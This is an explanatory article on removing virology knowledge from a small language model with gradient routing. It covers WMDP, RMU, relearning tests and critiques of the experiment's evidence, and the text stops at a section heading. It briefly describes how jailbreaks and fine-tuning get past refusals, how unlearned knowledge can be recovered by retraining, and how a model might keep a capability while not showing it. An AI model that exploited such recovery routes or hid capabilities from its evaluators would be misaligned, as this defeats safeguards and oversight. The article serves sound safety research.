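# Removing virology knowledge from a small language model with gradient routing

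## Why remove virology knowledge, and what counts as removal

Gradient routing trains a neural network so that chosen data can change only chosen parts of it. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) used it on a language model of about 0.7 billion parameters. They steered what the model learned from 20 virology-related tokens (words or fragments of words) into a small set of neurons, then deleted those neurons. They repaired the damage with a little ordinary training and briefly tried to teach the model virology again. Afterward, the model still predicted virology text worse than before the deletion, but it predicted ordinary text almost as well as before.

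### Loss, gradients and neurons

A language model is a program that uses a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, to compute a probability for every token that might come next in a text. During training, an optimiser adjusts the parameters so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next in real text. A model trained on enough text about influenza comes to predict the right protein name where a sentence calls for one, and in that sense it has some knowledge of influenza, although nobody entered the facts by hand.

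Loss measures how poorly a model predicts a text. For one token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, so the loss is 0 if that probability is 1 and about 2.3 nats if it is 0.1. Researchers average this over a text and report it in nats per token. Raising $e$ to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. In the virology experiment, the loss on virology text ended 0.182 nats above its starting point, so the perplexity rose by a factor of $e^{0.182} \approx 1.20$, or about 20%.

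To lower the loss, the training program calculates, for each parameter, how much the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly. Together these values form the gradient, which the optimiser uses to shift every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. The calculation, called the backward pass, runs from the prediction back through the layers of the network. In ordinary training, every token can affect the parameters in every layer, so knowledge of viruses can end up in any of them, mixed in with everything else. Gradient routing changes the backward pass.

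The model in the experiment is a transformer, the standard design for language models. It is a stack of layers, each with an attention block, which carries information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward block, or multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. The MLP expands the numbers for a position into a wider hidden layer, applies a simple nonlinear function and compresses the result. Each dimension of that hidden layer is an MLP neuron. Ablating part of a trained network means setting it to zero, so that it contributes nothing for any input. Cloud and colleagues ablated 80 MLP neurons in each of the first eight layers, 640 in all.

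### Why virology is hard to separate

In 2025 Anthropic switched on stricter protections for its model Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI treated its ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry as a precaution. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026) quotes both companies' statements as the reason for its work on withholding such knowledge.

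The usual safeguard is to train a model to refuse dangerous requests. But users can get around refusals with adversarial prompts (jailbreaks), and anyone who holds the weights of an openly released model can train the refusals away. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue for removing the dangerous knowledge itself, because a model without it could not reveal it even after a successful jailbreak.

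Deciding what to remove is difficult because the same knowledge can serve both helpful and harmful purposes. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example "What features of viral surface proteins are recognized by human antibodies?" A vaccine developer needs the answer, but someone who wants a virus to escape the immune system might need it too. An attacker can also break an obviously harmful request into several questions that look as innocent as this one. Whether the answer does harm depends on who is asking, but removal withholds the knowledge from everyone. Wybitul, who also worked on the gradient routing experiment, would prefer to verify users and give those with credentials access to sensitive material. Li and colleagues similarly suggest giving the public the altered model and approved researchers the original.

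Beyond the overlap in individual questions, Cloud and colleagues point out that general biology contains much of what a weapon-maker would have to know. A model trained without any weapons text might still learn enough from ordinary sources, but discarding all of those sources would make it useless for biology. The boundary is blurred even in their own list of 20 tokens, which includes "cell", "DNA", "tumor" and "vaccine" alongside "influenza" and "viruses". They suggest that gradient routing may plausibly allow a better tradeoff, without claiming that it eliminates the tradeoff.

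### The text that stands for virology

An experiment of this kind needs a forget set, which is text the model should become bad at predicting, and a retain set, which is text it should stay good at predicting. Cloud and colleagues took their forget set from WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), which Li and colleagues built as a public test of hazardous knowledge. The test has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, with about 1,270 in biology according to *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026). Topics in the biology questions include the history of biological weapons, methods for reconstructing viruses, viral vectors like those used in gene therapy, and research that makes pathogens more transmissible.

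Along with the questions, Li and colleagues released the WMDP-bio forget set and a matching retain set of general biology papers. The forget set consists of papers from PubMed, a database of biomedical literature, that the question-writers had used as sources. O'Brien and colleagues count 24,453 documents in it. Cloud and colleagues used FineWeb-Edu instead of this retain set. FineWeb-Edu is a large collection of educational web pages, and they also trained their model on it. They therefore compared virology papers with educational web pages in general, which doesn't show how much the deletion hurt neighbouring parts of biology.

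WMDP is deliberately a proxy, because a public list of truly dangerous facts would help people who want to misuse them. Its questions cover precursors, neighbours and components of hazardous knowledge, and experts removed anything sensitive. Some evidence suggests that the proxy works. Li and colleagues withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, and the models they tested scored about as well on these as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning.

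But this only links one set of factual questions to another. Building a weapon takes more than recall, and Li and colleagues say that a high score does not make a model dangerous. O'Brien and colleagues add that real capability may require skills such as using tools, and that the test is easy to game, because always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the biology questions right, where guessing would get 25%. The gradient routing experiment is even further removed from real capability, because it measures how well the model predicts the wording of the papers, not how well it answers questions. Much of that wording is ordinary scientific English, so a higher loss could partly reflect that the model has become less familiar with how such papers are written, as well as that it has lost facts.

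### Lacking knowledge and not showing it

A model can do badly on a forget set while the knowledge is still in its weights. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) demonstrates this with a model that, after unlearning, had largely stopped giving the names of certain invented authors when asked. When the researchers supplied the part of the answer sentence before the name, the model filled in the correct name about 90% of the time, so the unlearning had mostly suppressed the form of the sentence.

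Cloud and colleagues reserve the term "robust unlearning" for models that lack the internal mechanisms a task requires, as opposed to models that merely perform poorly on it. A stricter definition comes from Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*. Take the question whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If the true answer had been the other year, the weights after unlearning should not be predictably different. In symbols, with $Y$ for the answer, $\theta$ for the trained weights and $U$ for the unlearning procedure, removal is complete when

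$$I(U(\theta), Y) = 0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The definition only makes sense for facts that nobody could guess from the rest of what the model has learned.

Nobody can calculate this quantity for a real model, so researchers use relearning tests. They train the altered model on forget-set text and measure how quickly the old performance returns. If the knowledge was only suppressed, a few training steps may be enough to bring it back. If the knowledge is gone, the model has to learn it again from scratch, which should take longer and require text that contains it.

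Deeb and Roger point out that, without a reliable baseline, the number of training steps needed to restore knowledge doesn't show whether training uncovered it or taught it again. An experiment in *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) has this problem. Training restored a supposedly erased secret within one to three steps, but an unedited model took two. A probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, gave stronger evidence because it still detected the memorised secret perfectly.

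Deeb and Roger's remedy is to split the facts the model was meant to forget into two groups, chosen so that knowing one doesn't help a model infer the other. They retrain the model on one group and test it on the other. If accuracy recovers on the second group, those facts must still have been in the weights. A failure to recover is weaker evidence, because a method could hide each fact in a different place, so that retraining on some wouldn't restore the others. The test also needs independent facts, so it is hard to apply to a broad skill or to prose. Cloud and colleagues used the simpler kind of test, retraining on virology papers and measuring loss on other virology papers.

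### Unlearning afterwards, or filtering beforehand

Post-hoc unlearning starts from a finished model and changes it until the knowledge stops appearing. The best-known method for hazardous knowledge is RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which Li and colleagues released together with WMDP. It trains the model a little further to minimise

$$\|M(x_f) - v\|^2 + \alpha\,\|M(x_r) - M_0(x_r)\|^2.$$

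Here $M$ denotes the activations in a chosen part of the model being altered, and $M_0$ denotes those in the original model. The first term pushes the activations on forget text $x_f$ towards a random vector $v$, so that later layers receive something close to noise. The second term keeps the activations on retain text $x_r$ close to their original values, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms.

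CUT, an earlier form of the method, lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the WMDP biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to guessing, and barely changed its accuracy on college biology. But the model's accuracy on a standard set of virology questions also fell, from 52.4% to 22.9%, so it lost harmless introductory virology too.

Retraining undoes most of the unlearning. Deeb and Roger applied RMU and two other methods to an 8-billion-parameter model, retrained it on 628 of the forgotten facts and tested it on 157 others. For knowledge from the model's original training, accuracy recovered to at least 88% of what the untouched model reached after the same retraining. Guessing alone would give a much lower ratio (a third, if the untouched model got 75% right on four-option questions). Two of the methods resisted retraining much better on invented birthdays that the researchers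 had added by fine-tuning, which suggests that tests on implanted facts make unlearning look more effective than it is.

Methods published since 2024 have not solved this problem. *BLADE* (2026) reports that its own method and a competing one both become less effective after a single pass of retraining over the forget set, and *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, still lists true forgetting as an open challenge. Removing the responsible neurons after training does not seem to work either. Cloud and colleagues cite earlier research in which models pruned to remove a concept relearned it very quickly, perhaps because the right parts of a network are hard to find once training has spread the knowledge across it.

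Data filtering avoids the search by removing the unwanted text before training begins. If the filter catches everything, the model never learns the material and an attacker has nothing to uncover, so Cloud and colleagues treat filtering as the gold standard. But catching everything is difficult when training collections run to hundreds of millions of documents or more, and a list of forbidden words cannot distinguish a laboratory protocol from advice to cover your cough so as not to spread pathogens. O'Brien and colleagues therefore pass documents containing suspicious words to a trained classifier, but classifiers make mistakes too. They can miss dangerous documents, which the model may then learn from, and discard harmless ones that would have taught it some biology.

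Filtering also requires training a model from scratch. Deeb and Roger considered that impractical for fixing existing models, but filtering takes little extra computing for a developer who is about to train a new one. O'Brien and colleagues kept their filter below 1% of the computing used for training. Gradient routing also acts during training, so it has the same requirement and has to improve on filtering, because anyone who can label the virology text could simply delete it. Cloud and colleagues argue that labels are never complete, and that routing a few labelled examples may cause the model to store related learning from unlabelled text in the same neurons, an effect they call absorption.

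## How training steered virology into chosen neurons

### Multiplying gradients by a mask weight

The ordinary backward pass uses the chain rule. Picture the network as a graph in which each node is a computed value, such as the output of one neuron, and each edge leads to another value that depends on it. To find how the loss $L$ depends on a node $v$, the training program looks at every node $u$ that uses $v$ directly. It multiplies the effect of $u$ on the loss by the effect of $v$ on $u$, then adds up the products. Gradient routing puts one more factor into each product. Let $g_i(v)$ stand for the routed derivative of the loss with respect to $v$ on the $i$-th piece of training data. The rule that Cloud and colleagues give is then

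$$g_i(v) = \sum_{u} m_i(v,u)\; g_i(u)\; \frac{\partial u}{\partial v},$$

where the sum runs over the nodes $u$ that use $v$ directly, and $m_i(v,u)$ is the mask weight on the edge from $v$ to $u$. The calculation starts at the loss itself, where the derivative is 1, and works backwards. If every mask weight is 1, this is the ordinary chain rule. A weight of 0 stops the gradient at that edge. A negative weight reverses it, so the update makes the prediction slightly worse. Because the weights carry the index $i$, they can differ from one piece of data to the next, and "virus" and "table" can update different parts of the same network.

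The forward pass stays as it was, with every neuron taking part in every prediction. In PyTorch, a standard library for training neural networks, the whole method comes down to one line:

```
x = mask * act + (1 - mask) * act.detach()
```

Here `act` is the output of a layer, and `act.detach()` is a copy with the same values that PyTorch treats as a constant when it computes gradients. The two terms add up to `act` whatever the mask is, so the prediction doesn't change. In the backward pass the constant term contributes nothing, so the incoming gradient is multiplied by `mask`. If a gradient of 0.4 arrives at a neuron, a mask weight of 1 passes on 0.4, a weight of 0 passes on nothing, and a weight of −0.75 passes on −0.3. The extra multiplications add negligible time to training.

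To remove a capability, Cloud and colleagues use this rule in a procedure they call Expand, Route, Ablate. They first add neurons to certain layers of an untrained model. They then train the model from scratch, reducing the mask weight of the original neurons in those layers on selected forget tokens so that the added neurons do most of the learning. Other text updates all parameters as usual. Finally, they delete the added neurons and train briefly on retain text to repair the damage. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) later adopted the procedure for reinforcement learning. Alex Turner (2024), who supervised the research by Cloud and colleagues, warned in a talk also called *Gradient Routing* against the simpler method of penalising a model for predicting forget text correctly, because the model might keep the capability and just not show it in the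 situations that training covered.

### The virology model

For the virology experiment, Cloud and colleagues modified nanoGPT, a compact open-source program for training transformers. Their model has 20 layers and represents each position in the text with 1,536 numbers. The 640 target neurons are the first 80 MLP neurons in each of the first eight layers. If the MLPs have the usual hidden width of four times 1,536, the target neurons make up about 1.3% of the MLP neurons in those layers. They chose MLP neurons based on earlier evidence that transformers store facts there. Steering learning into attention heads had worked less well, because deleting the heads badly hurt performance on the retain set.

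The 20 routed tokens are "COVID" (with and without a space before it), "RNA", "DNA", "PCR", "infections", "genome", "virus", "viruses", "gene", "mutations", "antibodies", "influenza", "bacteria", "bacterial", "cell", "herpes", "pathogens", "tumor" and "vaccine". Many of these are general biology terms. The routing also did not depend on neighbouring words, so "cell" in "prison cell" and "cell" in a paper on infection were treated the same.

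In other ways the list is very narrow. It has "gene" and "infections" but not "genes" or "infection". It has "DNA", "RNA" and "PCR" only without a leading space, and vocabularies of this kind normally have a separate token for the form with a space. The routing therefore probably missed "DNA" in phrases like "the DNA". Most words in a virology paper are not on the list, so the method can only work if routing the listed tokens also leads the model to store other virology knowledge in the chosen neurons.

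On a routed token, the mask weight was 1 for the target neurons and $-5 \times 10^{-8}$ for the other MLP neurons in the same eight layers. The negative weight flips the gradient's sign but shrinks it by a factor of 20 million, so updates from other tokens in the same batch far outweigh it. All other tokens had a mask weight of 1 everywhere, so the target neurons also learned from ordinary text. This is a reason to expect that deleting them would harm more than the model's virology knowledge.

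Cloud and colleagues also added an L1 penalty to the loss, equal to $10^{-7}$ times the sum of the absolute values of the MLP activations in the eight layers. This penalty favours having few active neurons, which should make it easier to confine a topic to 80 neurons. The method needed careful tuning, including of which tokens to route, how many neurons to set aside, what mask weights to use and how strong to make the penalty. Cloud and colleagues say that this tuning might be too expensive with larger models.

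The training text was about 13 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu plus roughly half of the WMDP-bio forget set, which Cloud and colleagues added to make sure the model saw virology. Training ran for 10,000 steps of about 1.3 million tokens each. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, rose for 2,000 steps and was then scheduled to fall along a cosine curve until step 60,000. On the standard form of this schedule, it would still have been about 96% of its peak when training stopped. Models usually improve a good deal as the rate comes down, so this one could probably have reached a lower loss on both kinds of text.

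### Following one token back through the network

Suppose the training text contains the sentence "The laboratory isolated the virus from a bat." After "The laboratory isolated the", the model predicts the next word, "virus", and its error there produces a gradient.

The mask could apply at this position, where the model has to predict "virus", or one position later, where it reads "virus" and has to predict "from". The first would steer what the model learns about when to expect the word, and the second would steer what it learns about the words that follow. Cloud and colleagues specify the first for a related experiment on the word "California". For the virology tokens they give only the list and the weights, so they probably used the same placement there, and the rest of this example assumes they did.

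The gradient enters the network at layer 19, the last one. Layers 19 to 8 have no masks, so the error on "virus" adjusts their attention blocks and MLPs as in any other training. In layer 7, the gradient reaches the MLP from the output side. Each neuron there has input weights, which determine when it becomes active, and output weights, which pass its value on. The mask sits between them, so the output weights of every neuron get their normal update. Beyond the mask, the input weights of neurons 0 to 79 also change as usual, but those of the other neurons hardly change.

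The gradient can bypass the MLP because each block in a transformer adds its output to a running total, called the residual stream, and the gradient can flow straight back along that total. It updates the attention block of layer 7, continues through layers 6 to 0 in the same way, and ends at the embeddings, the vectors that represent the input tokens.

"Virus" therefore still updates most of the network. Again assuming the usual MLP width, the mask at this position blocks the update to about 75 million input weights, roughly a tenth of the model's parameters. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) identify the unmasked layers and the output weights as routes by which forget text still reaches the rest of the network. Their variant masks the gradients of parameters instead of activations.

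The one-line code also seems to let virology reach neurons outside the target set through attention. The model can use earlier words such as "laboratory" and "isolated" to predict "virus", so the gradient from that prediction flows back to their positions too. If each position has its own mask, and the word being predicted there isn't on the list, the mask is 1 for every neuron. The error on "virus" can then change the input weights of any neuron in layers 0 to 7. Routing in this form favours the target neurons but doesn't confine virology to them.

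### How 20 tokens might stand for a field

Cloud and colleagues propose that absorption works as a feedback loop. Training on routed tokens such as "virus" and "influenza" first makes some of the target neurons respond to passages about viral disease, which helps predict those tokens. Since the forward pass uses the whole network, the same neurons are also active when such a passage contains an unlisted word, such as "capsid" (the protein shell of a virus), and they contribute to that prediction. The error on "capsid" flows back through them and makes them better at predicting this word too. They then have more influence on the next related prediction, and the loop repeats.

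For removal to work, the other neurons also have to learn less about virology, and nothing forces this. "Capsid" has a mask weight of 1 everywhere, so any neuron may learn from it. The argument that they will learn less anyway is that training only corrects the remaining error. If the target neurons already supply the information that a passage is about viruses, supplying it again elsewhere does little to reduce the error. Cloud and colleagues say only that a feature induced in one neuron might not develop elsewhere. The argument seems stronger for broad features, like the topic of a passage, than for single facts. If a detail about one protein doesn't help predict the listed words, there is no obvious reason for it to collect in the target neurons.

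The "California" experiment gives some support for the idea. Cloud and colleagues trained a model of 303 million parameters and routed that token to a single dimension of the residual stream in layers 6 to 18. They then ranked the vocabulary by how closely each token's output vector lined up with that dimension. "California" came first, "Oregon", "Colorado", "Texas" and "Sacramento" were in the top ten, and the top 300 included "Schwarzenegger" and "almonds". Shifting that dimension by a fixed amount during text generation made the model write about California and other states.

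Routing one word had produced a broad feature. But related words have similar output vectors in ordinary language models too, so any dimension that raises "California" would probably raise "Oregon" somewhat. The ranking also can't show whether the rest of the network lacked knowledge of California, which removal requires. Only later work measured where unlabelled text updates a network.

### The trial on children's stories

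Cloud and colleagues made their main comparisons on a much smaller model of 28 million parameters, which they trained on 400,000 simple children's stories written by a language model. The forget set was every story containing "tree", "forest", "woodland" or one of their plurals, about a fifth of the total. They added 64 neurons to each of the first five layers.

The masks were more elaborate than in the virology experiment. Each token in a forget story had its own mask weight for the original neurons, based on how much more often it occurred in forget stories than in the others. For "tree" the weight was −0.75, so those neurons received updates that made them worse at predicting the word. For "bird", which is common in both kinds of story but more common in forget stories, the weight comes to about 0.27, and for "room" it was 1.

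After deletion and a short repair on 64 retain stories, the loss on forget stories was 1.91, compared with 1.47 for a model trained normally. Cloud and colleagues then ran relearning tests with 4, 16 or 64 forget stories. The routed model was almost as hard to reteach as one that had never seen a forget story, while less than a batch of data restored a model treated with RMU. This is the best evidence in the paper that routing can do more than hide a capability, though the topic was trees and the text was very simple.

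In a comparison that bears more directly on absorption, Cloud and colleagues labelled only a random part of the forget stories and treated the rest as retain text. They report that with these limited labels their method beat RMU, data filtering and DEMix. DEMix gives each layer separate MLPs, called experts, for different kinds of text, and in this test the researchers deleted the forget expert after training. Only one expert processes a given text, so when an unlabelled tree story goes to the retain expert, the forget expert's features can't help predict it. The retain expert has to learn about trees separately, so absorption can't start.

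But the advantage over data filtering was small. With 60% of the forget stories labelled, Cloud and colleagues measured a forget loss after retraining of 1.53 ± 0.02 for the routed model and 1.49 ± 0.02 for the filtered one. The normally trained model had a forget loss of 1.47 without retraining, so little of the removal survived retraining with either method. With every story labelled, routing did not beat filtering. The labelled stories were also a random sample, so they resembled the unlabelled ones. The virology experiment requires harder generalisation, from a short ad hoc list of words to a whole technical literature.

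Routing also made the small model worse at predicting retain stories, with a loss of 1.67 compared with 1.59 for normal training. Cloud and colleagues attributed this partly to the large share of forget stories, and found a negligible gap when the share was 5% or less.

Their sample texts, from models trained on more stories, show the damage. Given an opening about a big oak tree, the model that had never seen a tree story continued fluently but treated the tree as a person: "He was very shiny and bright, and his name was Bob." The routed model produced broken sentences such as "So one day it got a yummy." Even after an opening about a girl named Lily, one of its stories had "a sad boy sitting bald man sitting heart empty". Some of the higher forget loss must therefore come from damaged grammar rather than ignorance of trees.

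A control model had the same added neurons, L1 penalty, deletion and repair, but no routing. Deleting its added neurons had a negligible effect, so removing 64 neurons per layer is harmless unless routing has first made the model depend on them. For the virology model, Cloud and colleagues report neither such a control nor a comparison with data filtering or RMU.

### The tug of war between neurons

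Cloud and colleagues also worried that their method might produce a high forget loss without removing much knowledge. At every position, training raises the score of the correct token and lowers the scores of all the others. Routing largely shields the original neurons from updates at positions where "tree" is correct, but they still receive updates at positions where it is wrong. Training could therefore make the original neurons push the score of "tree" down everywhere, and make the added neurons push it up hard enough to compensate. Cloud and colleagues call this an "internal tug of war". Deleting the added neurons would leave only the downward push, so the loss on "tree" would rise sharply even if the network retained much of its knowledge about trees.

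The negative mask weight in the children's stories model makes this worse, because it trains the original neurons directly against the routed words. The near-zero weight in the virology model avoids that added effect. The basic imbalance remains, though the unmasked output weights may reduce it.

As a check, Cloud and colleagues compared the routed models with the model that had never seen a forget story, measuring loss separately on the routed and non-routed tokens in the forget stories. On average, the routed models did worse than the comparison model on the non-routed tokens and better on the routed ones. A tug of war should have concentrated the extra loss on the routed tokens, so the result counts against it as the main explanation. But the result doesn't establish that the models lost knowledge of trees, because broken grammar would also raise the loss on non-routed tokens. Cloud and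 colleagues describe these measurements as preliminary and the learning dynamics as an open question.

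## What the losses show after deletion and retraining

After training the virology model, Cloud and colleagues set its 640 target neurons to zero. They then repaired the model by training it on FineWeb-Edu for 32 steps of 128 sequences, each 1,024 tokens long, or about 4.2 million tokens in total. They blocked gradients to the deleted neurons during this repair, so the rest of the network had to compensate for the deletion. Finally, they tested relearning by training the model for 20 steps on only two samples from the WMDP-bio forget set.

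The researchers measured the loss on held-out text before the deletion, immediately after it, and after retraining. For the final virology figure, they used the lowest loss during the 20 retraining steps. If anything, this choice makes the removal look weaker, but an attacker could also stop retraining when the loss was lowest.

The table gives the losses in nats per token, with the change from the starting value in brackets.

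| Text | Before deletion | After deletion | After repair and retraining | Final change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-bio forget set | 2.596 | 4.283 (+1.687) | 2.778 (+0.182) | +20% |
| WMDP-bio forget set, routed tokens not counted | 2.567 | 4.205 (+1.638) | 2.738 (+0.171) | +19% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 2.925 | 4.864 (+1.939) | 2.957 (+0.032) | +3% |

Cloud and colleagues call these results "striking" and take them as evidence that they had robustly removed virology capabilities. The final loss rose almost six times as much on virology papers as on web pages. But the model's perplexity on virology papers went from 13.4 to 16.1, which is still lower than its perplexity on web pages (19.2 at the end). Scientific papers may be easier to predict, so this comparison doesn't measure knowledge, but the model clearly still predicted virology papers fairly well.

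### Deletion hurt ordinary text more

Deleting the target neurons damaged the model more on ordinary web pages, where it multiplied perplexity by about 7, than on virology papers, where it multiplied perplexity by about 5.4. Some general damage was likely, because the target neurons had also learned from ordinary text. But in the children's stories experiment, deletion did no harm to the control model, which was trained without routing. Damage on this scale therefore suggests that routing had made the virology model depend heavily on its target neurons for all kinds of text.

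The loss on ordinary text ended near its starting value only because of the retraining, which undid about 98% of the rise in loss on FineWeb-Edu and about 89% of the rise on the forget set. The claim that virology knowledge was removed depends on the difference between those two percentages.

If the method worked as intended, the target neurons did some general processing, which the rest of the network could quickly take over, and stored virology knowledge, which a few million tokens of web text could not replace. That would produce these figures, but they might also have a simpler cause. The retraining used FineWeb-Edu, and a model usually improves most on the kind of text it is training on.

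Cloud and colleagues also don't report losses after the repair but before the virology retraining, which makes the relearning test's final virology loss of 2.778 hard to interpret. If the repair alone had lowered the loss to 2.79, the two samples would have taught the model almost nothing, and the knowledge would look hard to recover. If the repair had lowered it only to 3.0, the two samples would have restored more than half of what was still missing, and a few more might have restored the rest.

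### Leaving the routed tokens out of the count

Most of the rise in virology loss comes from words other than the 20 routed tokens, which include "virus" and "influenza". To check whether the deletion had only made the model less likely to predict those tokens and left its other virology knowledge intact, Cloud and colleagues recalculated the loss on the same papers without counting the positions where a routed token was the correct answer. The final rise was still 0.171 nats.

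The two virology rows also allow a rough estimate of what happened to the routed tokens themselves. If they make up a share $p$ of the text, and their own loss rose by $\Delta$, then

$$0.182 = p\,\Delta + (1-p)\times 0.171.$$

Cloud and colleagues don't report $p$. If it were 3%, $\Delta$ would be about 0.54 nats, so the loss on the routed tokens would have risen about three times as much as the loss on the rest, but those tokens would account for only about 9% of the total rise. A larger $p$ would bring $\Delta$ closer to the average.

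This is good evidence against the trivial explanation and also counts against the "internal tug of war" as the main cause. It is weaker evidence that the model lost knowledge of virology as a field, because the remaining words include close relatives of the routed ones, such as "genes", and all the ordinary scientific English in the papers. It would have helped to measure the loss on papers from a branch of biology that has little to do with viruses. If that loss had also risen by 0.17 nats, the model would have lost some of its grasp of scientific writing or of biology in general. A rise of only 0.03 would suggest that it had lost knowledge of virology in particular.

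### An unequal test

Nina Panickssery raised the most serious objection to the relearning test in a comment on LessWrong, an online forum where the researchers had presented the work. The model had recovered on ordinary text after training on many different examples, but for virology it trained repeatedly on the same two. A smaller recovery on virology therefore didn't prove that virology was harder to relearn.

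The repair took 32 steps of 128 sequences each, or 4,096 sequences in total. Panickssery put it at 32 different examples, so the imbalance between the repair and the virology retraining was much larger than Panickssery assumed. Cloud and colleagues don't give the length of the two virology samples. If each filled one sequence of 1,024 tokens, the model saw about 2,000 times as much distinct text in the repair as in the virology retraining. If every repetition of the samples is counted, it still saw about 100 times as much.

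Withstanding retraining on two papers is a very low standard for "robust" removal, because someone who wanted the knowledge back could train on thousands. The comparison with FineWeb-Edu makes the standard look higher than it is. It makes sense to keep a relearning test small, since any model will learn virology from scratch if it sees enough papers.

Jacob Goldman-Wetzler, one of the paper's lead authors, accepted the criticism. His reply, which appears in *All of Jacob G-W's Comments + Replies*, explained that the researchers had thought of the repair as a "coherence" step to restore a badly damaged model, and had noticed that it lowered the loss on both kinds of text. They had since replaced the test with one in which they retrained the model on its original training mixture, which contains both FineWeb-Edu and some of the WMDP-bio papers. They did this 12 times with different data. The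 loss on FineWeb-Edu returned almost to its old value, while the virology loss stayed around 0.1 nats above its own.

That is a perplexity about 11% higher than before the deletion, compared with 20% in the original test. Goldman-Wetzler argued that if the deletion had not affected virology specifically, both losses should have recovered at roughly the same rate, because the model was training on the same mixture from which it had originally learned both kinds of text.

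This partly answers the objection. The virology text is no longer two repeated samples, and the 12 repetitions make it unlikely that the gap depended on an unlucky choice of text. But virology is a small part of the mixture. Half of the forget set is about 12,000 papers, and even if they averaged 10,000 tokens each, they would be only about 1% of the 13 billion training tokens. If the new retraining was about as long as the original repair, the model would have seen about 40,000 tokens from these papers, or four papers of that length.

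The two losses might recover at different speeds even without routing, because the mixture contains so little virology. Models tend to learn common patterns faster than rare ones, so even if deletion damaged all of the model's knowledge equally, the loss could recover faster on ordinary web text than on specialist papers. Measuring that difference would require putting an unrouted model through the same deletion and retraining.

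The revised result is also poorly documented. The figure of about 0.1 nats comes only from the forum reply, which gives neither the exact losses nor the spread across the 12 repetitions. The second version of the paper by Cloud and colleagues, from 29 November 2024, reports the original test.

### Comparisons that are missing

To separate the effect of routing from the effects of deletion and uneven recovery, the researchers would have had to train a second 0.7-billion-parameter model in the same way but without routing, by setting every mask weight to 1, and then delete the same neurons. The control for the children's stories doesn't show how quickly a larger model would recover on virology papers. If the unrouted model also ended with a virology loss well above its starting point, routing would explain less of the result.

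Such a model would also make it possible to measure how much the method harms performance. The starting losses in the table come from the virology model after it had trained with routing and the L1 penalty, so the rise of 0.032 nats on FineWeb-Edu measures only the damage that remained after deletion and retraining. Any harm from routing during training is already included in the starting loss of 2.925. Cloud and colleagues did not measure that harm, but it may well have been small, judging by the children's stories, where the harm shrank when forget text was rarer.

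A model trained only on FineWeb-Edu, without the virology papers, would provide a baseline for judging the rise of 0.182 nats. If that model had a loss of 2.80 on the forget set, the routed model, at 2.778, would have lost almost everything it had learned from the papers. If the filtered model's loss were 3.2, the routed model would have kept most of it. The comparison would still need care, because FineWeb-Edu surely contains many pages about viruses, and filtering those out too would raise the loss further.

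In an online comment, Sanderson interprets the virology figures as showing that partly labelled gradient routing is much less effective than the filtering of O'Brien and colleagues. That may be right, but a rise in loss in one model can't be compared directly with results from different models and tests.

Testing RMU, a method already known to be shallow, on a model of this size would have shown whether the relearning test could detect shallow removal. If the RMU model's loss had also stayed 0.18 nats above its starting point after 20 steps of retraining on two samples, passing the test would mean very little.

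Nobody compared gradient routing with RMU on virology, and the results on children's stories make that comparison more important. In the second version of the paper, Cloud and colleagues report that when every forget story was labelled, routing was no more robust than RMU after they corrected for the general damage that routing did to the model. Using both methods together worked better than either alone. Routing might still have beaten RMU on virology, where the labels were incomplete. A similar correction for virology would subtract the rise in loss on FineWeb-Edu from the rise on the forget set, reducing it from 0.182 to 0.15 nats.

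Cloud and colleagues report one set of losses for the virology model, with no error bars. On the children's stories, they trained at least five models for each setting. The forget loss of 1.91 after deletion and repair was an average over 60 runs, with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.05. That interval implies a standard deviation of about 0.2 nats between runs, which is as large as the whole virology effect.

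The larger model may well vary less, and comparing a model with itself before and after deletion cancels out some of the variation. Still, another run with the same settings could plausibly have ended at +0.1 or +0.3. The 12 repetitions in the revised test varied the retraining data but not the original training, so they can't rule this out. The method's sensitivity to its settings is another reason for doubt, because researchers who tune a method until it works tend to report a favourable run. Each additional training run would have required another 13 billion tokens.

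### From loss to hazardous ability

Cloud and colleagues did not test the model on the WMDP questions. Doing so might not have helped much, because a model this small, trained on so little text by current standards, would probably have scored close to guessing before the deletion, so the score would have had no room to fall. Loss is more useful here because it registers small changes in weak models. The experiment also cannot show that deletion made a dangerous model safe, because the model was almost certainly too weak to help anyone build a weapon even before the deletion.

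The average loss over all tokens also doesn't show which tokens the model became worse at predicting. A rise of 0.182 nats could mean that it became slightly worse at all of them. If the rise were spread evenly, the probability of each correct token would fall by about 17%, so a protein name that used to get a probability of 50% would now get about 42%. The model would still rank the right name first in most sentences, and someone asking it questions would hardly notice the difference.

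The same average rise could also come from large increases on a few tokens. If only one token in 20 depended on specialist knowledge and the whole rise fell on those tokens, the loss on each would increase by about 3.6 nats, and the probability of the protein name would drop from 50% to about 1.3%. The model would have lost most of its specialist knowledge, even though its perplexity had risen by only 20%.

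These two cases would have very different implications for safety, and the published averages don't show which one occurred. Leaving out the routed tokens helps only a little, since it removes 20 words and leaves protein names and laboratory terms averaged together with "the", "was" and "results". A separate loss for names, quantities and steps in procedures would have come closer to measuring what a misuser needs.

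## Later tests with larger models and stronger relearning

Since 2024, researchers have tried gradient routing with different masks, larger models and much longer relearning tests. None repeated the virology experiment exactly, and the two main follow-ups labelled whole documents instead of 20 tokens. Their results are better evidence of whether routing can remove knowledge durably than of what the 2024 model had lost.

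### Masking parameters instead of activations

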